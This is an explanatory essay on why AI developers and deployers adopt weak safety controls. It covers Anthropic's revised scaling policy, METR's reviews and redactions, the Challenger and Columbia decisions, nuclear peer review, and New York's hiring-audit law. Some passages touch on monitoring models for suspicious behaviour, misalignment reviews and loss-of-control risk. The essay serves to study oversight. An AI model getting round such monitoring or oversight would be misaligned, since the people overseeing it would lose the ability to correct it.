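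| Google DeepMind | Put deployment or development on hold if safeguards are not ready, or take additional measures (2024) | Adoption of its safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones (2025) |
| Meta | Stop development if a Critical risk cannot be reduced; counts a risk only if the model would "uniquely enable" the harm (2025) | |

The commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* objected that even OpenAI's original rule stopped development only after a model had become critically dangerous. A safer rule would stop development as soon as the next step could plausibly produce such a model.

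The competitor clauses differ in how hard they are to use. OpenAI's 2025 clause requires the company to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve a Risk Report if comparison with competitors plays a major part in the decision to proceed. Meta put the comparison into the threshold itself, which covers only harm that its model would uniquely enable. If a rival's model already offers the same dangerous help, Meta's model does not meet that definition, so Meta has no exception to announce. All four companies promised in Seoul to stay below their thresholds or not proceed, with no exception for competitors.

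The argument for a marginal-risk clause is reasonable for misuse but much weaker for loss of control. If a terrorist can get the same help from another company's model, a company may prevent very little by withholding its own. But each additional unsafe system is another chance to lose control. Suppose five companies each run a system with an independent 0.2% annual chance of causing a catastrophe. The fifth company adds almost as much risk as the first. One company may also use its clause to relax its safeguards because of a rival, which the rival can then cite to relax its own.

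### The motive not to declare a threshold crossed

Anthropic also gave a reason for the rewrite that would apply even without competitors. If crossing a threshold triggers very expensive duties, a company has a motive to conclude that its model has not crossed it.

Suppose that a company expects to lose 100 if it releases a dangerous model without stronger safeguards, and that the safeguards would prevent the whole loss. If they cost 5, the company should adopt them once it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. If the only adequate safeguard is a pause that costs 60, the company will wait until it thinks the chance is above 60%. The more expensive a policy makes the duty, the more evidence the company will want before it admits that the duty applies.

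Anthropic's experience roughly fits this pattern. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low, though it had no proof that the risk was high. Those safeguards were manageable. The next set would have required protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without a pause, potentially of several years, or security measures that slowed the company about as much. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", but does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

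This is one employee's account, written to defend a change they had led. Still, it is an awkward admission about their own company, which makes it more believable.

Competitive pressure matters because the evidence leaves so much room for judgement. Anthropic says its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it cannot make a strong case that the risk is low, though passing does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, it also has more powerful models.

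Anthropic responded by making the duties less demanding. A company could instead let someone else decide whether it has crossed the threshold. It could also return to tests fixed in advance, which Anthropic gave up in 2024 because they could miss new risks or be too cautious. Or it could add earlier thresholds with milder duties, so that no single decision is so burdensome. In version 3.0, Anthropic says adding them may be sensible for its AI research threshold.

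### What happened when Anthropic met a threshold

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Its policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still listed version 3.4 as current. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report.

The AI research threshold soon mattered. In version 3.0, a model met it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways under the revised policy. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" progress at twice the normal pace, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial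 part of the increase.

In August, Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed that threshold by 15 July. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold. A small change in method could have reversed the answer, because the result was so close to two.

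On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

No pause was required. Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. Its plans at this threshold include the following:

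- keeping central logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models
- carrying out the moonshot security research
- testing systematically whether its models have dangerous tendencies
- publishing Risk Reports on the results, with outside review

Only the industry-wide recommendations call for a strong argument that even the most capable states could not cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security close to RAND's fourth level.

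Under the old policy, the same finding would have been much more disruptive. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 took its AI research threshold from the highest one in the previous policy, and Karnofsky read the old policy as requiring a pause or slowdown once that threshold was crossed. Anthropic would have had to stop, use its escape clause, or rewrite the policy at the last moment.

The episode is also weak evidence that expensive duties had discouraged Anthropic from declaring the threshold met. Less than nine months after removing those duties, Anthropic made the declaration on the basis of a forecast, without waiting for proof. But it had other reasons to do so, since its AI research had sped up and investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of a share prospectus.

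Competition also limited the openness that Anthropic had offered in place of the pause. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers cannot check the conclusion without the evidence.

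ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before, despite calls by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for everyone to slow the growth of capabilities. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

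In the two-company game, a company that sincerely preferred that both adopt the control would still skip it while its rival could, and would lobby for a penalty on both for skipping it, so this behavior need not be hypocritical. A company that wanted only to look responsible could do the same, but the size of its lobbying effort would be better evidence of sincerity than its statements. In early 2026, Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic's advocacy for regulation fell short of what its own argument required.

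### The dispute over dropping the promise

Karnofsky, who does not regard the new policy as a regrettable necessity, argues that a safety policy should aim for the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain", because burdensome rules with small benefits lead staff to satisfy only the wording and turn people against safety work in general. The old policy worked when its target was ambitious but achievable, as when it pushed many separate teams to build and maintain the classifiers against weapons misuse. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not otherwise have made them so robust. When the target was security against states, teams could only try approaches that were unlikely to succeed, or make small improvements and hope that the deadline was far away.

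Karnofsky also questions whether weight security deserved so much attention. He still considers it extremely important, but he thinks concentrating on it may have led Anthropic to neglect many small, unglamorous improvements that protect against a wider range of attacks. This is a fair challenge to any ranking that puts weight security first, although it does not make the theft of a dangerous model less harmful.

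Karnofsky rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the AI race. In that game, two companies would rather both adopt a safety control than both skip it. But he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

The difference affects which remedy works. Suppose B does not value the control and gets only 1, instead of 3, when both adopt it. B then gains 3 by skipping when A adopts, so a penalty of 2 is no longer enough. A's promise to adopt if B does will not persuade B, because B gets 1 whether both adopt or both skip. A company facing such a rival would need a stronger regulator, and setting a good example would achieve little.

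Karnofsky also doubted that any leading company would pause for long because of a voluntary policy, so little would be lost by admitting this. OpenAI did pause training in August 2026, six months after Karnofsky wrote this, but one pause does not show that a written promise would reliably lead to another.

Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but later viewed it more favourably. They reasoned that Anthropic could keep its promise to pause and follow through, keep the promise but use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option, partly because relying on the escape clause would tempt the company to argue that its additional risk was small even when it was not. They also thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway.

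They still had serious concerns. A company that breaks a promise to pause attracts far more attention than one that publishes a report admitting high risk and then carries on. Other developers might copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and usually decides what to redact.

Their most useful criticism is that Anthropic could have promised more on its own. They suggest minimum staffing or investment for the Roadmap's goals, and board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level. They say these steps would be a relatively small burden, so competition is a much weaker excuse for leaving them out than for dropping the pause.

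Other critics replied that a promise was never binding if its author could withdraw it. Some said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy to them as a firm commitment, and that people had chosen jobs partly because of it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for making the policy seem binding, but points out that the company could always revise it.

Accepting this defence means accepting much of the criticism. If Anthropic was always free to remove the promise, then the promise offered little protection while it was in force, and people who relied on it were relying on the company's future judgement. It also means less was lost in February 2026 than the angriest reactions suggested. The old wording did expose Anthropic to embarrassment, since the company would have had to break its word or change it in public. In the game, embarrassment works like any other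 penalty, and it deters the company only if it outweighs the advantage of skipping the control.

Rewriting a policy before a deadline is usually less embarrassing for a company than breaking it afterwards. A law that only required companies to follow their own published policies would punish them for breaking a promise but not for replacing it with an easier one.

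## Why controls that can overrule executives are rarely adopted

An AI company has the final say at every stage if it writes its own safety policy, judges its own compliance and revises the policy whenever it likes. It could share that authority with other people for very little money, but they might then overrule its executives on decisions about the company's product.

### Advising and deciding

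Suppose a company is about to release a model. The head of the product is responsible for keeping the risk acceptable and for getting the model out on time. A risk officer questions the assumptions and the test results. An internal auditor later checks whether both followed the company's rules, and reports to the board. All three can do their jobs well without anyone having the power to stop the release. To create that power, the company has to give somebody, such as a committee of independent directors, a veto that the chief executive cannot overturn.

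Advice is useful because most executives do not want a disaster and will often listen. A risk officer can easily persuade them to wait when a delay would do the company little harm, but will find it much harder when a competitor is about to launch.

When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve AI companies' frameworks, the median score was 0% both for having an executive risk officer and for having a management committee on risk. Anthropic got 75% for its risk officer. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each got 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

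Expense and technical difficulty don't explain these scores well, since auditors cost little and need no new science. A low score may mean only that a company has not publicly assigned its auditors to catastrophic AI risk. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, employ internal auditors regardless of what their frameworks omit. Young companies also tend to create such roles late. Still, Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto, and a company could specify this in one sentence of its framework.

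### How Challenger's warnings became acceptable

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger on the cold morning of 28 January 1986. Thiokol's managers reversed the advice. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had burned through a booster joint that two rubber O-rings should have sealed.

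In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA and Thiokol came to accept damage to these rings. The same five steps recurred: a sign of danger appeared, officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When it returned safely, everyone came to expect the damage. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

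| Flight | What engineers found | Why they accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a ring that should not have eroded at all | Tests showed that a ring could still seal with deeper damage |
| February 1984 | Erosion again, and then on more flights | It was within the range of the tests, and there was a backup ring |
| January 1985 | After unusual cold, gas had blown past a main ring | The backup had held, and few expected such cold again soon |
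| April 1985 | A main ring had burned through and its backup had eroded | They blamed a badly seated ring and tightened the leak test |

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission investigating the accident, attacked this use of the tests. NASA had claimed a safety factor of three because a ring had eroded only a third as far as it could before failing. Feynman replied that nobody had designed the rings to erode, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

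After the damage in April 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, imposed a launch constraint, which formally barred further flights until NASA had dealt with the problem. Mulloy could also waive the constraint, and he did so for six flights in a row. The commission found that the senior officials responsible for Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

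On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers expected the rings to be at about 29°F. They recommended waiting for at least 53°F, the lowest temperature in their flight experience. NASA's booster managers disputed the reasoning, and Thiokol asked for a break to confer. One of its executives told the head of engineering to put on a "management hat". Four managers then decided in favour of launching, without letting the engineers vote. NASA's booster managers did not tell the officials who made the final decision that the engineers had objected.

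The engineers had a stronger case than they presented. They compared only the flights with damage, and because damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F, temperature seemed to matter little. The commission later added the undamaged flights. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had suffered damage, compared with three of about 20 warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would have been under 0.5%.

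Vaughan concluded that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. After years of approved flights, everyone, including the engineers, had come to treat erosion as an ordinary problem, and NASA's procedures required numbers that the engineers did not have. This conclusion may excuse the managers too much, since the engineers did oppose the launch. Giving the engineers a vote would probably have stopped this launch. But some of them had accepted the damage after earlier flights, and an independent reviewer who had sat through the same meetings for years might have done the same.

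### Columbia and the technical authority

After the Challenger accident, NASA set up a headquarters safety office that reported to the administrator, but the shuttle programme still paid for much of the safety work on its own flights.

During Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the shuttle's left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven people aboard. NASA's design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris, but foam had come off so often that managers regarded it as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) observed that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have demanded proof that it was safe.

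The board also examined the schedule. NASA had committed to launching a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. The board concluded that this deadline had influenced many decisions in the months before Columbia's flight. It thought the deadline might also have subtly affected how managers handled the foam, including a strike the previous October. This finding is cautious because nobody can show what the same managers would have done with another year.

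Its remedy was an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and not responsible for cost or schedule. Only this authority could set the technical requirements or waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. If it had existed in 1985, Mulloy could not have waived the launch constraint alone.

NASA created an engineering and safety centre in 2003 and gave its chief engineer independent technical authority in 2005. It soon split this authority into separate lines for engineering, safety and health, and the officials who held it could appeal disagreements up to the administrator. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against the next shuttle launch because foam might still come off the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew could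 shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials did not appeal, and the flight went well.

Griffin, NASA's most senior official, still made the final decision. But unlike the officials in charge of Challenger's launch, he heard the objection, and he had to answer it in public.

### Peer review at nuclear plants

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, typically inspect each plant every two years. INPO grades the plants and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives at a private meeting. Poor grades can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. INPO cannot close a plant, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can.

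*Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) describes how INPO complained privately for years about poor performance at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. The regulator shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan did not address failings in senior management, and both the president and the chairman left within months. INPO's criticism helped to remove them only after the regulator had closed the plant.

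Unplanned automatic shutdowns at the typical US reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to around zero in the 2000s, by INPO's figures. Peer review probably contributed, but regulation also tightened over the same period, and operators had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns. On visits to the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, both peer reviewers and government inspectors missed corrosion that had gone on for years. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

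Conditions were also unusually favourable. Most American utilities in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so a company lost no customers by showing its problems to another utility. Every operator knew that another accident anywhere could close the whole industry. AI companies have the same reason to watch each other, since one company's accident could close their industry, but they compete directly for customers and staff.

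### How well surveys predict accidents

A company could try to improve its safety culture, the shared habits and attitudes that affect how people treat risk, without giving anyone a veto. Researchers usually measure safety culture with staff surveys, and the results weakly predict accidents. Sharon Clarke's 2006 review of many studies estimated a correlation of about −0.22 between the safety climate employees report and accidents, which accounts for around 5% of the variation in accidents.

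Part of the relationship also runs from injuries to survey scores. Beus and colleagues (2010) found that past injuries predicted scores slightly better (−0.29) than scores predicted later injuries (−0.24), presumably because an accident changes how people see their workplace. Most of these studies counted ordinary injuries, which were a poor guide to the risk of an explosion at Texas City.

Morrow and colleagues (2014) compared a survey of nearly 2,900 employees at 63 American nuclear plants with the plants' operating records. Plants with better scores had some better results in the same year, but the scores were less closely linked to results the following year. Surveys seem useful for finding out whether workers are worried. BP's survey at Texas City found that they were, but nobody outside management could use the results to stop the restart.

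### Who can stop a release at an AI company

The Future of Life Institute has compared how AI companies' 2025 frameworks divide up these roles.

| Company | Who advises or reviews | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership, which may reject the group's advice | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive and that officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust review decisions first |
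| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety Council | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" | Not stated |
| Meta | Research and product teams, sometimes a wider review group | A leadership team, membership not stated | Not stated |
| xAI | Owners of individual risks | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI has the clearest written veto over executives. Its executives can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, a power the Future of Life Institute recommended removing in July 2026, but the board's committee can reverse their decision or order a different course. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it also agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the committee could halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

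Formal power over a chief executive can fail in practice. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who removed him lost their seats. Although the dispute was not about stopping a particular release, a committee that wants to block one has to consider whether staff and investors would accept the decision.

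Several councils review safety plans at Google DeepMind. In July 2026, the institute could not tell which of them, if any, can halt a deployment independently of executives. It recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer, so the low score for that role still seems to apply there. The institute also urged Meta to establish audits of its framework.

Anthropic has had a named risk officer for longer, and the board and the Trust must now approve some decisions to proceed. The Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, is one of the company's founders. A founder has authority that an outside appointee would lack, but is also making decisions about a company they helped build. Some of the independent powers have also gone unused. The Trust may request an outside review of Anthropic's Risk Report, but had not done so for the August 2026 edition, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic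 Risk Report*.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has since given outsiders a stronger position than its 2025 framework did, although they still cannot stop a release. METR's earlier reviews depended largely on what Anthropic chose to send. In one of them, METR (2026) found that the February Risk Report's section on AI automating research did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or delete anything from it, but it deleted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

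Anthropic gave METR far more access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

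While that work was under way, Anthropic formally announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees got company equipment and desks. They could publish their conclusions without a veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic kept the right to demand redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the earlier scoring, no company had promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, and this arrangement goes some way toward such a promise.

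METR's access let it compare what Anthropic wrote publicly and privately. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its August report than in the public one that the acceleration was below a factor of two. In private, Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording may have been accurate, but it omitted how close the result was to a threshold in Anthropic's own policy. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low.

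For October, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The published evidence alone is not enough to settle this. Using a score that combines many benchmarks, METR estimated that progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The redacted evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

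METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. McCandlish defended the redactions but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check.

Anthropic had more formal power over the earlier review and used none of it, probably because the reviewers had seen little that a competitor would want. Once METR had access to valuable secrets, Anthropic redacted heavily. An outside reviewer may have to choose between seeing the most important evidence and being able to publish it. Letting a regulator or a board committee read the full version would reduce this problem without giving the secrets to competitors.

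Companies also control what outside reviewers can see. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the study the company dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have shown outsiders how much of its most valuable resource Anthropic uses for safety, which no published framework reveals.

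METR's position also has weaknesses. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, so METR had that person's work checked by a colleague without that conflict. METR's need for good relations with companies also shaped the process in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

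The reviews may still have had an effect. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from the reviews and Anthropic's policy that the company had probably already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's own declaration came five days after METR published, but the planned share sale gave the company another reason to disclose, so the timing does not show that METR caused the declaration.

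### The case for leaving the decision with executives

Anthropic controls what evaluators publish because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. These are good reasons to restrict publication, but they do not apply to an internal committee, whose members can read everything and keep it confidential.

xAI's framework gives a reason that does bear on who decides, which is that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh a risk that one benchmark has identified. A reviewer whose only job is to prevent disasters gets no credit for a useful product and may refuse too often. Executives have to consider both, and it is easier to hold them responsible if nobody else can block their decisions. Stelling and colleagues also accept that discretion may be practical while the science is so uncertain.

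How much this matters depends on what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, and testing correctly identifies 60% of the dangerous models and 60% of the safe ones but gives no clear answer for the rest. That leaves 4 dangerous and 36 safe models in doubt.

| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| Release unless tests show danger | 4 | 0 |
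| Hold back unless tests show safety | 0 | 36 |

The stricter rule is better if releasing a dangerous model does more than nine times as much harm as holding back a safe one. Suppose the company would bear only a tenth of the harm from releasing a dangerous model but all of the harm from holding back a safe one. It would then prefer the stricter rule only if the total harm from a dangerous release were more than 90 times the harm from holding back a safe model. When the ratio is between 9 and 90, executives who faithfully served the company would release models that the public would want held back. Better information would not remove this disagreement, because the company would still bear only a tenth of the harm from a dangerous release.

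A veto holder could instead be too cautious, especially if nobody blames them for delays. A company could limit this by restricting the veto to severe risks and requiring written reasons within a fixed time. If that still took too much authority from the chief executive, the company could copy NASA's 2006 arrangement. The chief executive could still overrule the risk officer, but would have to hear the objection first and explain the decision to the board in writing.

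## How the pattern appears in organisations that deploy AI

Most organisations that use AI did not train it, so they cannot protect the model's weights or decide when its training should stop. But they do choose which tasks to give the system, what it can access, who reviews its output, how to log its failures, and whether anyone can switch it off.

### What a deployer controls

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle complaints and pay refunds. Under the hierarchy of controls used in workplace safety, the shop's options rank roughly as follows.

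| Level | What the shop could do | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Leave refunds to staff | Nobody giving the task to the agent later |
| Substitution | Use a tool that drafts replies but cannot send them or pay anyone | Staff reading the drafts |
| Engineering | Make the payment system reject any refund by the agent above $50, and let the agent see only the order in question | Correct settings |
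| Administrative | Write a policy, train staff, and have a clerk approve each refund | People's attention, every time |
| Lowest | Warn customers that the replies may be wrong | Customers noticing mistakes |

A log of the agent's actions cannot stop a bad refund, though it helps the shop find the cause and prevent the next one. An off switch limits the damage only if somebody notices in time. If a fault made the agent pay one wrong $50 refund every minute from Friday evening until Monday morning, the shop would lose $180,000 over those 60 hours. A rule in the payment system that suspends the agent after 20 refunds in an hour would limit the loss to $1,000.

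None of the stronger options costs much. An engineer could probably add the $50 limit in a day. But the shop loses convenience, because staff must again handle every larger refund, which is the work it bought the agent to avoid. A written policy on responsible use leaves the agent as useful as before.

Even a policy achieves little if the organisation doesn't know which AI systems it has. In April 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of AI at four state agencies, which used it for tasks such as monitoring prisoners' phone calls and catching fraudulent driving licence applications. According to GovTech, the audit covered January 2019 to November 2024 and found that safeguards had not kept pace with the technology. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* quotes DiNapoli's summary: "no inventory, limited training, and inadequate safeguards".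 Each agency had largely worked out its own approach.

New York City has a similar problem. City & State New York (2026) reported in August that the city still relied on its agencies to disclose which AI tools they used. A city spokesperson said the latest annual list contained a record number of tools, but that may reflect better reporting, more AI use, or both.

Training and an inventory are easy controls, so these audits fit the weaker version of the pattern, in which some organisations adopt hardly any controls. But four agencies in one state are a poor guide to deployers in general, and public auditors rarely check private companies.

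### What buyers can learn about an AI agent

A deployer that wants to choose a safe agent has to rely heavily on what the seller discloses. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected information made public by the end of 2025 about 30 widely used agents. They recorded 45 items for each agent, eight of them about safety and evaluation. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Safety accounted for 18% of all entries in the index but 59% of those left blank.

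| What the seller documents | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| At least one general compliance standard, such as SOC 2 for data protection | 25 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A scheme for outsiders to report security flaws | 18 |
| An AI safety framework | 15 |
| Isolation of the agent from other systems (sandboxing) | 9 |
| Built-in limits on what the agent's tools may do | 8 |
| Results of the company's own safety tests | 5 |
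| Safety testing by a third party | 3 |

General certificates are more common than evidence about how the agent itself behaves. Only four agents had a system card that covered the agent as well as the model inside it. Covering the agent matters because a model that answers questions safely may still do harm once it has a password and tools.

These figures describe only public documents. A seller may isolate its agent without saying so, and a large customer may learn more under a confidential contract. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and only four of the 30 developers gave them substantive comments. Still, a small business choosing between two products will usually have little information beyond the public documents.

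Agents sold to businesses had the least information available, with 66% of their safety entries blank, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Sellers of these products often leave the safeguards to the customer. For seven of the 13 business products, sellers described guardrails that customers could set up, but no sandboxing. Some of these products have no way to stop a single agent without stopping all the others.

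Breeze, a tool from the software company HubSpot for building such agents, shows how responsibility is divided. A customer fills in a template, and by default a person must approve the agent's actions. The customer can also set events to trigger the agent, which may then work in the background without approval. Breeze runs on OpenAI's models and chooses which one to use. HubSpot doesn't know everything its customers will use the agent for, and the customers can't inspect the model. A company that has tested a model only through another company's product may also not know whether last month's test results still apply.

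This is another reason to limit access. The shop's $50 limit works whichever model the agent uses, and the shop can test the limit without the seller's help.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 makes some controls compulsory for employers that use automated employment decision tools, such as software that scores or ranks job applicants. These employers must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results online, and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

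The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 35% divided by 50%, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination and deserves investigation.

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can comply and keep using it, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Employers must tell applicants how to request a different process but usually do not have to provide one. The city therefore chose a fairly easy control, one that is visible and takes no decision away from management.

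The audits also leave a lot out. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Most employers lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors can usually see the training data or how the software works internally. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) criticises the law for ignoring the rest of the hiring process. That study used five years of decisions at Barcelona's public employment service to follow applicants through every stage. It also found that the software's seller knew things the deployer did not.

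The rules let employers that use the same product pool their data, which can hide bias. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for one job, and the reverse for another. In the pooled data it selects 90 of 200 people of each sex, so the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 1, although it is 0.5 for each job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which examines data from the hiring software company pymetrics, therefore argues that auditors should analyse each position separately.

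### Employers who decide whether the law applies

A tool falls under the law only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that treats the tool's score as the most important factor therefore needs an audit, while one that uses identical software but treats the score as one of four equal factors does not. Each employer makes this judgement about itself, and the law provides no formal way to challenge it.

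*Null Compliance* (2024) examined the result. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

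Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 95% of employers with no audit on their websites broke the law. Such an employer may not use this kind of tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, may be waiting for an auditor, or may have an unfavourable audit that it would rather not publish. The study's term for this situation is "null compliance", in which the absence of a report is not evidence of a violation. *Applied and Filtered* later mistakenly described the 5% as a share of *covered* employers, although nobody knows how many were covered. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

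The published audits look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer had taken down a report with two low ratios before the students began their search.

Employers have a financial reason to behave this way. A single violation that continues for a year brings at most $547,500 in daily fines, while publishing a bad ratio could help applicants bring a much more expensive discrimination case. The organisation that would be harmed by a finding also decides whether to make it, as with Anthropic's capability thresholds.

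One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for its New York jobs. This counts as elimination on the hierarchy, and the law may have caused it. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, since no one has to audit the recruiters who replaced the software.

### What the comptroller found

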